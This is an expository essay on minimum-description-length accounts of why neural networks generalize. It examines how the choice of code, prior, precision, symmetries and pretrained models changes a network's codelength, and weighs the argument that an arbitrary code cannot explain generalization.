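# The arbitrary choice of code in description-length explanations of neural network generalization

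## Codes, priors and the claim that networks generalize because they compress

A neural network computes its predictions from many adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights so that the network labels a collection of examples correctly, and the network generalizes if it also does well on other examples. The generalization gap is the difference between the network's error on new data and its error on the training data. Some explanations of why this gap is often small rely on the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen began to develop in 1978. According to this principle, the best model of some data allows the shortest total description of the data, including the description of the model itself. On this view, large networks generalize because they and the labels they fit together have a short description. The length of that description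 depends on the code used to write it, which someone has to choose.

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) made the need for an explanation hard to ignore. In its experiment, standard image classifiers were trained on true labels and then again on random ones. One classifier, a small version of the Inception network, had 1,649,402 weights and was trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Without regularization (methods such as weight decay that discourage overfitting), it reached 100% accuracy on the training images both times. On test images it scored 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78%, no better than guessing, after training on the random ones. Adding random cropping and weight decay raised the true-label test score only to 89.05%.

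Both runs used the same architecture, number of weights and optimizer, so none of these alone can account for the difference. Classical measures of capacity, which count the different labelings a network could fit, cannot account for it either, because networks like these seem able to fit practically any labeling. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can fit every possible labeling of *n* points in *d* dimensions.

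The MDL explanation is based on how much information about the labels the weights must store. Random labels follow no pattern, so weights that reproduce them must store them in some form, more or less one by one. True labels depend heavily on the images, so weights that reproduce them may need to store much less. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, frame this as a communication problem. Alice has a set of inputs and their labels. Bob has only the inputs, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. A network that predicts the labels well would help, but Bob doesn't have the trained network, so Alice must convey it to him somehow, and the bits she uses to do that count toward the total.

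If Alice uses no model, she needs log₂ *K* bits to encode each label from *K* equally likely classes. The labels for MNIST's 60,000 training images of handwritten digits therefore take 60,000 × log₂ 10 = 199 kbits (thousands of bits), and those for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images take 50,000 × log₂ 10 = 166 kbits. A scheme compresses the labels only if it needs fewer bits than these baselines.

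No code is likely to compress random labels much, because there are far fewer short bit strings than possible label sequences. Blier and Ollivier use this to show that the chance of saving more than δ + 1 bits over the uniform code on uniformly random labels is at most 2^−δ. For random labels on CIFAR-10, the chance of saving more than 21 bits out of 166,000 is therefore below one in a million, whatever network Alice uses, provided that she and Bob fixed their code before the labels were drawn. If she can send the true labels in, say, half the bits the uniform code needs, she has found a regularity in them.

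A counting argument also links compression to performance on new data. A code can describe at most 2^*k* different weight settings in *k* bits or fewer. When *k* is much smaller than the number of bits in the labels, it is very unlikely that one of those settings would match all the training labels and yet do badly on new images from the same source. Learning theorists have used this reasoning to prove bounds on error on new data, and Blier and Ollivier cite a 2003 result by Blum and Langford that any scheme for compressing the labels yields such a bound.

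### Codes and probability distributions

In MDL, a code assigns each object in a set its own string of bits, called a codeword. No codeword may be the beginning of another, which makes the code a prefix code and lets a receiver read a run of codewords without separators. Peter Grünwald's *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives the codewords 0, 10 and 11 as an example. The codewords 0, 10 and 01 do not form a prefix code, because 0 is the beginning of 01. An object's codelength is the number of bits in its codeword.

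Here are two prefix codes for the same four objects.

| Object | Code A | Codelength | Implied probability | Code B | Codelength | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 00 | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| b | 01 | 2 | 1/4 | 10 | 2 | 1/4 |
| c | 10 | 2 | 1/4 | 110 | 3 | 1/8 |
| d | 11 | 2 | 1/4 | 111 | 3 | 1/8 |

The columns of probabilities come from the Kraft inequality. It states that a prefix code with codelengths *L*(*u*) exists if and only if

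$$\sum_u 2^{-L(u)} \le 1.$$

This is because each codeword uses up a fraction of the possible strings. Once Alice has assigned the string 0 to an object, no other codeword can start with 0, which rules out half of all possible strings. The codeword 10 uses up another quarter. The fractions add up to 1 for both codes in the table, with four quarters for code A and 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 for code B. Codewords of lengths 1, 2, 2 and 2 would need fractions that add up to 1.25, so no prefix code has these lengths.

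Since the numbers 2^−*L*(*u*) are positive and sum to at most 1, they can serve as probabilities. Conversely, any probability distribution *P* over the objects yields a prefix code with lengths −log₂ *P*(*u*), rounded up to whole bits. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) therefore treats codelengths and probabilities as interchangeable up to rounding. The rounding hardly matters for a dataset, because Alice can encode the whole sequence of labels as one object, so that rounding adds at most one bit in total. Most authors allow fractional codelengths. Choosing a code for networks thus means choosing a probability distribution over them, which is the prior if it is fixed before the labels are seen. Alice need not believe that nature draws networks from this prior, and Grünwald insists in his tutorial that using a code commits nobody to the view that the matching distribution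 generated anything.

Which of the two codes is better depends on how often Alice has to send each object. If the four objects turn up equally often, code A averages 2 bits per object and code B averages 2.25. If they turn up with code B's probabilities, code B averages 1.75 and code A still needs 2. In general, when objects come from a distribution *P*, the code built on *P* has the shortest average length. Swapping the codewords for a and d in code B shortens d's codeword from 3 bits to 1 and lengthens a's from 1 bit to 3, though neither object has changed. Someone who has already seen the message can even choose a code that gives that message the codeword 1, so it matters a lot whether the code is chosen before or after seeing the message.

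### Four codes for labels

Suppose for a moment that Alice and Bob both have the same model, with weights θ, which gives each possible label *y* of an input *x* a probability *p*_θ(*y* | *x*). The labels then cost

$$-\log_2 p_\theta(y_{1:n}\mid x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

bits. This is the cross-entropy loss, the quantity that ordinary training of a classifier minimizes, expressed in bits. The four codes below differ in how Bob comes by the model.

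In a **two-part code** Alice sends the weights first and then the labels. With a prior α over the weights the total is

$$L_{\text{two-part}} = -\log_2 \alpha(\theta) - \log_2 p_\theta(y_{1:n}\mid x_{1:n}),$$

and Alice picks the θ that makes the sum smallest. Weights that fit the labels better earn their place only if they save more bits in the second term than they add in the first. Weights are real numbers, though, and an exact real number would in general take infinitely many bits. As *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) points out, a probability density at an exact value of θ is not yet a code, and a two-part code has to specify a finite precision. The crudest option is the usual computer format with 32 bits per weight. At that rate the Inception network above takes about 53 million bits, more than 300 times the 166 kbits that the labels cost without any network.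 Pruning and rounding the weights gives much shorter codes.

The **Bayesian mixture code** sends no particular weights. Alice and Bob average the predictions of all weight settings, each counted in proportion to its prior probability, and use the average as their model:

$$L_{\text{Bayes}} = -\log_2 \int p_\theta(y_{1:n}\mid x_{1:n})\,\alpha(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

If the weights lie on a grid, the integral becomes a sum, and this code is never longer than the two-part code with the same prior, because the sum includes the term that the two-part code uses as well as others. The difference can be large for networks because many weight settings compute the same function or nearly the same one, and a two-part code uses extra bits to specify one of them. Nobody can calculate the integral exactly for a network of realistic size.

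The **variational code** is a workable substitute. Alice chooses a distribution β over weights, typically a bell curve around each trained value, and the codelength is

$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\left[-\log_2 p_\theta(y_{1:n}\mid x_{1:n})\right].$$

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of β from the prior α, that is, the average of log₂ β(θ)/α(θ) when θ is drawn from β. The "bits back" argument shows why this is the right code length for the weights. Alice draws θ from β, using the bits of another message she wants to send Bob anyway as her source of randomness. Once Bob has θ and the labels, he can work out β and recover those bits, so they are subtracted from the code length.

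What the formula buys is payment by precision. If the labels don't constrain a weight at all, Alice can leave its β equal to the prior and the weight costs nothing. Under a bell-curve prior, a weight whose β has the same centre and one eighth of the spread costs about 2.3 bits, against 32 in the crude two-part code. The variational codelength is always at least as long as the Bayesian one, and the excess measures how far β is from the exact Bayesian posterior. The same divergence appears in the PAC-Bayes theorems, which bound the generalization gap of networks drawn from β, as Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*

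With a **prequential code** Alice never sends weights or a distribution over them. She and Bob agree beforehand on an architecture, a training procedure with all its settings, and a random seed. She sends the first *t*₁ labels with no model. Both of them train the network on those labels and use it to encode the next block, then retrain on everything so far, and carry on to the end:

$$L_{\text{preq}} = t_1\log_2 K + \sum_{s=1}^{S-1} -\log_2 p_{\hat\theta(t_s)}\left(y_{t_s+1:t_{s+1}}\mid x_{t_s+1:t_{s+1}}\right).$$

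Here θ̂(*t*ₛ) denotes the weights after training on the first *t*ₛ examples, and *t*_S = *n*. Bob can decode the labels because he repeats each training run exactly. The total codelength is low only if the network predicts labels it has not yet seen well, starting when the training set is still small, so this codelength directly measures generalization.

It is less clear how much of the prequential message describes the network. Yang and colleagues observe that every bit in it encodes some label, yet Bob can end up with the fully trained weights. Blier and Ollivier estimate the weights' share by subtracting the final network's loss on the same labels from the prequential codelength. Prequential coding also has an implicit prior. The product of the successive predictions assigns a probability to every possible sequence of labels, and the architecture and training procedure determine those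 probabilities.

For simple statistical models, the choice among these methods makes little difference in the long run. If the data come from a well-behaved family with *d* parameters, the lengths of the two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes all equal the unavoidable randomness in the labels plus (*d*/2) log₂ *n* bits, to within a bounded amount. This result requires suitable priors and, among other things, that different parameters always give different predictions. Blier and Ollivier remark that deep networks usually satisfy none of its assumptions, so it gives no reason to expect the codes to agree for networks.

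### Kolmogorov complexity and the reference machine

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed an ideal counterpart to these practical codes. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs *x*. A thousand repetitions of 0001 have low complexity because a short loop prints them, whereas a thousand coin tosses almost always need a program about as long as the list of results. Program length is defined only relative to a particular universal computer or programming language, called the reference machine. If the machine's valid programs form a prefix code, the Kraft inequality applies and the weights 2^−*K* act as a "universal prior" that favours objects with short programs. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) gives the corresponding ideal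 for labeled data as the minimum, over all computable models *f*, of *K*(*f*) − log₂ *p*(*y* | *x*; *f*). No algorithm can compute *K* in general. A different reference machine gives different values of *K*, but the invariance theorem limits the difference to an additive constant that does not depend on the object.

So a choice of code remains even in the ideal case. Shaw and colleagues describe the prior in a two-part code as "potentially arbitrary". Grünwald warns in his tutorial that a procedure built on ad hoc codes for hypotheses is "in danger of becoming arbitrary", but replies that a more developed form of MDL restricts which codes can be used. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) go further and argue that no fact about which models are simple is independent of the encoding. Once a network is trained, anyone can write a code that gives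 it a one-bit codeword, even if the network memorized random labels. Since codelength depends on the chosen code, it is unclear what a short codelength explains.

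## The choices that fix a network's codelength

Before Alice can say how many bits it takes to send a trained network, she and Bob have to agree on what the message describes, how precisely it gives the weights, which prior they use, and what Bob already has when the message arrives. Any one of these choices can change the codelength of a large network by more than the 166 kbits needed to send all the CIFAR-10 labels without a model.

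### What the message describes, and how precisely

The message can describe the weights, the function that the weights compute, or only the labels, as in a prequential code. Generalization depends only on the function, so a code for functions would suit the explanation best. But finding a function's codelength would mean adding up the prior probabilities of all the weight settings that compute it. Nobody knows how to do this for a large network, so in practice people code the weights and accept a codelength longer than the function needs.

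The usual format of 32 bits per weight is itself a code, with a uniform prior over 2³² values for each weight. Wiedemann, Marban and colleagues point out in *Entropy-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that under a uniform prior, every network with the same architecture takes the same number of bits. The model's share of the total codelength is then constant, so minimizing the total is the same as ordinary training. A code can favor some of these networks over others only by giving them shorter codewords.

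If Alice rounds weights to a grid and then halves the spacing, each weight takes one more bit, so a million weights take another 1,000 kbits, six times as many as the CIFAR-10 labels take. Halving the spacing also halves the rounding errors and cuts the resulting increase in loss to roughly a quarter, so beyond some point a finer grid adds more bits than it saves. Gao, Li and Vitányi, in *Applying MDL to Learning Best Model Granularity*, complain that people often set such values ad hoc and propose choosing whichever value gives the shortest total description. They tested this on the sampling interval in a handwriting recognizer and on the number of hidden units in a small network that models a robot arm, and both times it picked the value that worked best in experiments. Minimizing the total description can therefore settle the precision, but only once the rest of the code, including the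 prior, has been chosen.

### The width of the prior

Suppose the prior for each weight is a Gaussian bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ, and the grid has spacing δ. A weight *w* then costs about

$$L(w) \approx \log_2\frac{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}{\delta} + \frac{w^2}{2\sigma^2}\log_2 e$$

bits. The logarithm grows with σ because a wider curve spreads the same probability over more grid points. The *w*² term is the surcharge for weights far from zero, and it shrinks as σ grows.

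The choice of σ changes the codelength even when the network and data stay the same. Let the trained weights have standard deviation *s*. If Alice and Bob agreed on σ = *s*, the surcharge averages 0.72 bits per weight. If they agreed on σ = 2*s*, the logarithm is exactly 1 bit larger, but the surcharge drops by 0.54 bits to a quarter of its value, 0.18. The wider prior therefore adds 1 − 0.54 = 0.46 bits per weight, whatever the grid spacing. For a million precisely determined weights, the increase is about 459 kbits, nearly three times the 166 kbits needed for all the CIFAR-10 labels. A prior that is too narrow by the same factor adds 1.16 bits per weight.

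Alice can avoid this problem by measuring *s* and sending it to Bob first, which takes perhaps 32 bits. Wiedemann and colleagues do this for the whole distribution of weight values. Alice sends a table of the values and how often each occurs, then codes each weight with the matching probabilities. In their illustration, eight weights have only three different values, which occur three, three and two times. The weights then take about 12.5 bits and the table 105, compared with 256 bits for the weights in 32-bit format. Using a training objective based on this code, they shrank one image classifier 71-fold.

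This removes the arbitrary choice of width but not of prior. Their code still treats the weights as independent draws from a single distribution, so it cannot exploit any pattern in how the weights are arranged. They justify independence by arguing that the receiver knows nothing about correlations between weights. Other codes assume other regularities. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) derives a bound on test error from the codelength of a compressed network, and recommends a code that reflects the structure the compression imposed, such as many zeros. Alice can send the parameters of a prior in a few bits, but she and Bob still have to agree on the family of priors it belongs to.

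The figure of 459 kbits also holds only if the labels determine every weight precisely. By the bits-back argument, the variational code counts only the bits for the precision needed to fit the labels, so the prior's width makes no difference to a weight that the labels don't constrain. In an idealized case where the loss is quadratic in each weight separately, suppose the labels alone would determine a weight only to within *s*, the spread of the weights themselves. Doubling the prior's width then adds 0.23 bits to the total instead of 0.46. If the labels would determine the weight only to within 2*s*, the increase is 0.07 bits. In a network where the labels determine 50,000 weights precisely and don't constrain the other 950,000, doubling the width adds about 23 kbits.

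*Minimal Random Code Learning* (2018) notes that a sender can achieve bits-back codelengths only by sending the training labels along with the weights, and that it is unclear whether anyone can achieve them for the weights alone. This is not a problem in MDL, where the sender transmits the labels anyway, but it means that a network's variational codelength is not the size of a file that contains the network.

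### Different weights, same function

A code for weights also uses bits to specify differences that don't affect the output. If two hidden units in a layer swap places along with their incoming and outgoing connections, the network still computes the same function. A layer of 1,000 hidden units can be ordered in 1000! ways, and a code that lists the weights in order uses log₂(1000!), about 8,500 bits, to specify one of them. In *Universal and Succinct Source Coding of Deep Neural Networks*, Basu and Varshney (2018) prove that for large random layers of *N* units, leaving out the order lowers the average number of bits needed by log₂(*N*!). They also give an algorithm that comes within 2 bits of the resulting limit.

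That saving is certain but small. Two adjacent layers of 1,000 units have a million weights between them, which take up 32 million bits in the usual 32-bit format, and 8,500 bits is 0.03% of that. *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* (2021) examined whether counting these reorderings could explain why very wide networks generalize. Counting them could not explain it, because the number of bits left after subtracting the saving still grows without limit as the layers get wider.

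Rescaling the weights affects the codelength far more. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Multiplying a ReLU's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change the network's output. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect on a Gaussian code, using a network with a single hidden unit that computes *w*₂ max(*w*₁*x*, 0). With *w*₁ = *w*₂ = 1 and a prior of width 1, the *w*² terms in the codelength add up to 1.4 bits. With *w*₁ = 10 and *w*₂ = 0.1, they add up to 72 bits, and larger factors increase the total without limit.

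This symmetry was already a problem for researchers who explained generalization by the flatness of the minimum that training finds. At a flat minimum, small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss, so Alice can send the weights at low precision. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that the symmetries of ReLU networks can be used to construct an equivalent network whose minimum is arbitrarily sharper.

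A two-part code takes the minimum over all weight settings, though, so Alice can rescale the network first and send the equivalent version with the shortest code. The symmetry is a problem mainly for people who compute a codelength from the trained weights without rescaling them. Rouchouse and colleagues searched for the best rescaling of classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the divergence from the prior typically fell by a factor of about four. Some bounds on test error that had been above 100%, and therefore uninformative, dropped below it.

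Reorderings of the units all have the same codelength under a prior that treats the units alike, so picking the shortest version doesn't help. Alice can use bits-back coding again here, picking one of the equivalent versions at random and recovering the bits used to specify the choice. *Getting Free Bits Back from Rotational Symmetries in LLMs* (He, Flamich and Hernández-Lobato, 2024) did this with rotations of the weight matrices in language models and saved 3–5% of the storage without retraining. Ordinary transformers don't have these rotational symmetries. The models in the paper acquired them from the pruning method SliceGPT, so even the amount of redundancy depends on how someone chose to write the network down.

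### One code written out in full

Most MDL work on networks gives only a formula for the codelength, but *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) specifies an actual bit string that encodes the architecture and weights together. The scheme comes from *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021). The networks are small and recurrent, and they read a string one symbol at a time and predict the next symbol.

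The bit string starts with the number of units, then describes each unit in turn. A unit's entry gives its type (whether it adds or multiplies its inputs), its activation function, its bias and its outgoing connections. Each connection's entry gives the target unit's number, a weight, and one bit that marks the connection as forward or recurrent. A recurrent connection delivers its value at the next time step.

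The prefix code for a whole number is a run of 1s giving the number of binary digits, then a 0, then the digits, so 5 becomes 1110101. A weight is encoded as a fraction, with a sign bit, a numerator and a denominator. So 0.1, or 1/10, takes about a dozen bits, while 0.02234 is smaller but takes 57 because it has to be written as 1117/50,000. Abudy and colleagues want this result because a tiny number with many digits can store a lot of memorized data, and the usual penalties depend only on the size of the weights (L₁ adds up their absolute values, L₂ their squares).

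Each activation function also adds to the codelength: 0 bits for a linear unit, 2 for squaring, 4 each for a ReLU, a sigmoid or rounding down, and 8 for a step function. Lan and colleagues set these values by hand to build in "an intuitive measure of simplicity". The data part of the total is the usual cross-entropy in bits.

This codelength jumps whenever a fraction changes, so gradient descent can't minimize it. Abudy and colleagues instead used a genetic algorithm, which mutates a large population of networks and keeps those with the best scores. For each of six tasks, they seeded the population with a network that solved the task perfectly and checked whether the search kept it under each objective. The tasks were *n* a's followed by *n* b's, the same with *n* c's added, matched parentheses (Dyck-1), matched parentheses and brackets (Dyck-2), nested sums, and a toy fragment of English.

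| Task | Perfect starting network (bits) | Network chosen by MDL (bits) | Its test loss above optimum | Network chosen with L₁ (bits) | Its test loss above optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 139 | 139 | 0.1% | 460 | 0.2% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 241 | 241 | 0.0% | 366 | 0.1% |
| Dyck-1 | 113 | 113 | 0.1% | 753 | 7.5% |
| Dyck-2 | 579 | 327 | 2.0% | 1,629 | 16.1% |
| Nested sums | 967 | 431 | −0.4% | 1,268 | 1.0% |
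| Toy English | 870 | 414 | 2.0% | 1,215 | 12.6% |

On all six tasks, MDL came closest to the optimum and L₂ did worse than L₁. These results favor the scheme, but several of its choices could have been different. The Elias delta code, an equally standard prefix code for whole numbers, would shorten the encoding of 1117/50,000 from 57 bits to 42. Binary fractions would give 1/8 a short code but could not represent 1/10 exactly, and Abudy and colleagues reject them because they clash with intuitions about which numbers are simple. The activation functions could all have codes of equal length. The units are numbered, so the same network gets a different codeword when its units are listed in a different order. The precision of the weights is also a choice. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning Using Minimum Description Length* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir,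 2024) applies the same number code to networks trained by gradient descent, after replacing each weight with the nearest fraction whose denominator is at most 1,000.

Different coding choices probably would not have changed the outcome for Dyck-1, where the MDL network is 640 bits shorter than the L₁ one. The Dyck-2 result is more sensitive to the code. The perfect network was in the starting population, but MDL dropped it for a slightly wrong one that is 252 bits shorter and needs only 9 more bits for the training strings. Under a code that gave the two networks lengths within 8 bits of each other, MDL would have kept the perfect one. Anyone could write such a code by giving short encodings to the perfect network's building blocks, but they would have to know the solution first.

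Another of their experiments shows how strongly the fraction format affects the codelength. They took a perfect network for aⁿbⁿ and trained it further by gradient descent with no penalty. The codelength of its weights rose from 274 bits to 5,524, while its test loss rose from 0.1% to 0.2% above the optimum. Gradient descent without a penalty does not favor weights that are short fractions. Under a code that rounded the weights more coarsely, the codelength might hardly have changed.

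### What Bob has for free

Abudy and colleagues let the search use any activation function that appears in the perfect network for the task. For Dyck-2, the allowed functions included the remainder after division by 3, and for nested sums, the remainder after division by 4. A network's codelength counts the few bits needed to select such a function from the allowed set, but not the choice to include it in the set.

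Every code leaves some choices out of the codelength. In the prequential code, as Yang and colleagues note, these include the initial weights, the architecture and the training procedure. Wiedemann and colleagues also assume a shared architecture, and argue that its description would be negligible next to the weights. That is often fair. If Alice tries 1,000 random seeds or settings from a list that Bob also has and uses whichever works best, she can tell him which one in 10 bits. Those 10 bits should be counted, because she picked the seed or setting after seeing the labels.

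Giving Bob a pretrained network shortens the message much more. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) started from a 7.6-billion-weight version of the language model Qwen2.5 and trained it by reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 mathematical word problems. They froze all the weights and trained only 13 new numbers, using fixed random matrices to spread their effect across the network. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91%. (Another table in the paper gives 88.2% before training and 91.8% after.) The 13 numbers take 26 bytes, so if Bob already has Qwen2.5 and the random matrices, Alice can send him the improved model in 208 bits. If he doesn't have Qwen2.5, she must also send the frozen weights, which take about 122 billion bits at 16 bits each.

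*PACTran* (2022) describes the pretrained network as "encoded within the prior", so only the distance from it counts toward the codelength. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) reports the same effect for image classifiers. It fine-tunes a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. This network is much bigger than the ones the paper trains from scratch, yet the change from its pretrained weights is highly compressible. The paper also fits the prior on part of the training set itself. A large fraction of the data fitting then happens in the prior, and the final network looks very simple relative to it.

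A prior learned from other data is legitimate, because a bound on test error holds for any prior fixed before the examples it is applied to. With such a prior, 208 bits is a reasonable measure of how much the model had to learn from GSM8K after pretraining. It doesn't explain why a network with 7.6 billion weights generalizes, because the bits relevant to that question are in the pretrained model, which Bob already has. Even as a measure of what the model had to learn from GSM8K, the figure depends on the pretraining data. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems before. If those included GSM8K's own problems, the 208 bits leave out some information about the answers Alice is supposed to be sending.

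## The argument that an arbitrary code cannot explain generalization

A critic of the MDL account can turn its dependence on a code into an argument with four premises.

1. The account explains a network's generalization by the shortness of its description.
2. A description has a length only relative to a code.
3. For any network, some code gives it a short codeword and some other code gives it a long one.
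4. The account gives no reason to prefer one of these codes to the others.

The critic concludes that the choice of code, and not the shortness of the description, does the explaining.

Nobody disputes that length is relative to a code, and a short proof below shows that every network is short under some code. Some defenders deny premise 4, either because changing the reference machine changes description lengths by at most an additive constant or because they think a principle singles out one code as canonical. Learning theorists can instead accept all four premises and deny that the conclusion follows.

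### Earlier versions of the argument

The argument predates deep learning. In *The Relationship Between Occam's Razor and Convergent Guessing*, Wolpert (1990) argued that the coding length of a learning system is irrelevant to how well it generalizes, because only its guesses matter and the same guesses can be implemented in a short way or a long one. He also noted that a description yields a function only through some method of interpreting it, so someone could cheat by hiding the training data in the method, making the description of a well-fitting function meaninglessly short. He therefore required every method to be able to reproduce every possible training set. That requirement alone doesn't prevent cheating, because a code can describe every network and still give one of them a suspiciously short codeword.

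In *On The Bayesian Occam Factors Argument For Occam's Razor*, Wolpert makes a related objection to a Bayesian argument for simplicity. A model that can express many functions loses probability by spreading it among them, but he argues that this need not have anything to do with Occam's razor. In *The Role of Occam's Razor in Knowledge Discovery* (1999), Domingos accepts a preference for simple models because people understand them better, but finds no basis for a universal principle that simple models are more accurate.

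In a 1987 paper titled "Occam's Razor", Blumer and colleagues proved that an algorithm which always finds a fairly short hypothesis consistent with its data will, given enough data, probably predict new data well. In *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020), Daniel Herrmann proved a parallel theorem for an algorithm that considers only the most complex hypotheses, and argued that if the original theorem supports simplicity, his supports complexity. Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (2025) that a set of most complex hypotheses may not exist, since a hypothesis can have infinitely many representations of ever greater length. But they agree with Herrmann that the 1987 theorem does not justify Occam's razor, because the proof depends on how many hypotheses the algorithm considers. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) also concludes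 that the theorem isn't really about Occam's razor.

Cosma Shalizi's note *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* describes a learner that numbers all possible rules and, given *n* examples, considers only those whose numbers are primes up to *n*. There are roughly *n*/ln *n* of these. The chance that any of them fits all *n* examples despite having a true error of *q* or more is at most about *n*(1 − *q*)^*n*/ln *n*. With 1,000 examples and *q* = 2%, this is less than one in a million. When *n* is large, most of these rules have very long programs, but the bound still holds because the learner considers so few of them.

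In 1978, Judea Pearl wrote of his own results that simplicity was "only incidental to the analysis" and that any other set with the same number of hypotheses would have given identical results, as Sterkenburg (2023) recounts in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*. Sterkenburg considers it a deeper problem that any hypothesis simple in one language is complex in some other language, and he mentions "grue-like" problems in this connection.

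The philosopher Nelson Goodman defined a thing as "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green, and therefore also grue, but "all emeralds are grue" predicts that the emeralds people first examine after the date will be blue. Which hypothesis is shorter depends on which words the language already has, just as a network's codelength depends on which networks have short codewords. The definition of "grue" is longer in English because it has to mention the date, but Goodman pointed out that someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue before the date, green after it) would have to mention the date to define "green". Goodman preferred the predicates that people had used more often in past predictions, which in coding terms means a prior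 based on earlier tasks.

### Exchanging two codewords

Premise 3 has a short proof. Zhang and colleagues' small Inception network has 1,649,402 weights, so at 32 bits per weight there are 2^52,780,864 possible weight settings. Given any prefix code for these settings, let *h* be the network that memorized the random labels and *g* the network with the shortest codeword. The proof then swaps the codewords of *h* and *g*.

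The new list of codewords contains the same strings as the old one. So no codeword begins another, the Kraft sum is unchanged, and Bob can decode every message. Only two networks have new lengths:

$$L'(h) = L(g), \qquad L'(g) = L(h).$$

If every codeword is longer than one bit, Alice can give *h* the codeword 0 and put a 1 in front of every other network's codeword, making each of those one bit longer. She can then send Bob 50,000 random labels using one bit plus *h*'s small remaining loss, compared with 166 kbits under the uniform code.

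Alice can give a network a long codeword by swapping its codeword with the longest one in the code. In any prefix code for 2^52,780,864 objects, at least one codeword has 52,780,864 bits or more, because otherwise the Kraft sum would exceed 1. So the Inception network that learned the true labels, with its weights and test accuracy unchanged, has a codelength of one bit under one code and at least 52,780,864 bits under another.

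### A code can favor only a few networks

The exchange shortened *h* by lengthening *g*. Any other code that favors some networks must likewise give longer codewords to others, because no prefix code can describe more than 2^*k* networks in *k* bits or fewer. At most one in 2^52,600,000 of the Inception weight settings can therefore have a codeword of 166 kbits or less, which is the length of the labels encoded without a network. So although every network has some code that favors it, no code can favor more than a tiny fraction of all networks.

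Blier and Ollivier use the same counting to prove that random labels almost never compress. Their proof counts the programs for one fixed machine, so it works for any machine chosen before the labels are drawn. It fails if the machine is chosen afterward. Romano, Sigman and Figueira (2013) note in *LT2C2* that for any given sequence, some machine gives it minimal complexity, since a language can have a single symbol for the whole sequence. Each code has its own rare labelings that it compresses well, and random labels are very unlikely to be among them.

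Blier and Ollivier also ran the experiment, using a network with three hidden layers of 200 ReLUs each. This network can memorize random MNIST labels under ordinary training, but they trained it to minimize the variational codelength. On the true labels, the total codelength fell below that of the uniform code, and about half of the total was information in the weights. On random labels, the total settled at the length of the uniform code, and the weights contained no information. Both runs used the same type of code and the same architecture, so the choice of code cannot by itself explain the difference, which counts against the strong form of the critic's conclusion.

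### The learning-theory reply

Learning theory turns the counting argument into a guarantee about new data. Write *R*(*h*) for a network's true error, meaning the probability that it mislabels a new example, and *R̂*(*h*) for its error on *n* training examples. Suppose that the training examples and the new ones come independently from the same source, and that Alice and Bob fixed a code with lengths *L*(*h*) before drawing any training examples. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every network satisfies

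$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{L(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The square root is an allowance for overfitting. A longer codeword increases it, and more examples reduce it.

The proof starts with a single network that Alice picks before she draws any examples. Its training error is then an average over *n* independent trials, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that this average is too low by more than ε:

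$$P\left[R(h) - \hat R(h) > \varepsilon\right] \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Training, however, uses the examples to pick a network, so the guarantee has to cover all networks at once. The proof divides the permitted chance of failure, δ, among the networks, giving each network *h* the share δ2^−*L*(*h*). Setting the right-hand side of Hoeffding's inequality equal to this share and solving for ε gives the square root in the bound. The chance that the bound fails for at least one network is at most the sum of the shares, δ Σ 2^−*L*(*h*), which is at most δ by the Kraft inequality.

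Codelength is used in this proof only to divide up δ. Any other division would also give a valid guarantee, including one that favored networks everybody considers complicated. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, a sequel to his earlier paper, discusses how Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David treat the bound in their textbook. They first present it as a formal justification of Occam's razor, then point out that the choice of description language is free and conclude that "there is no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses". The learner only has to choose the language before seeing the training set.

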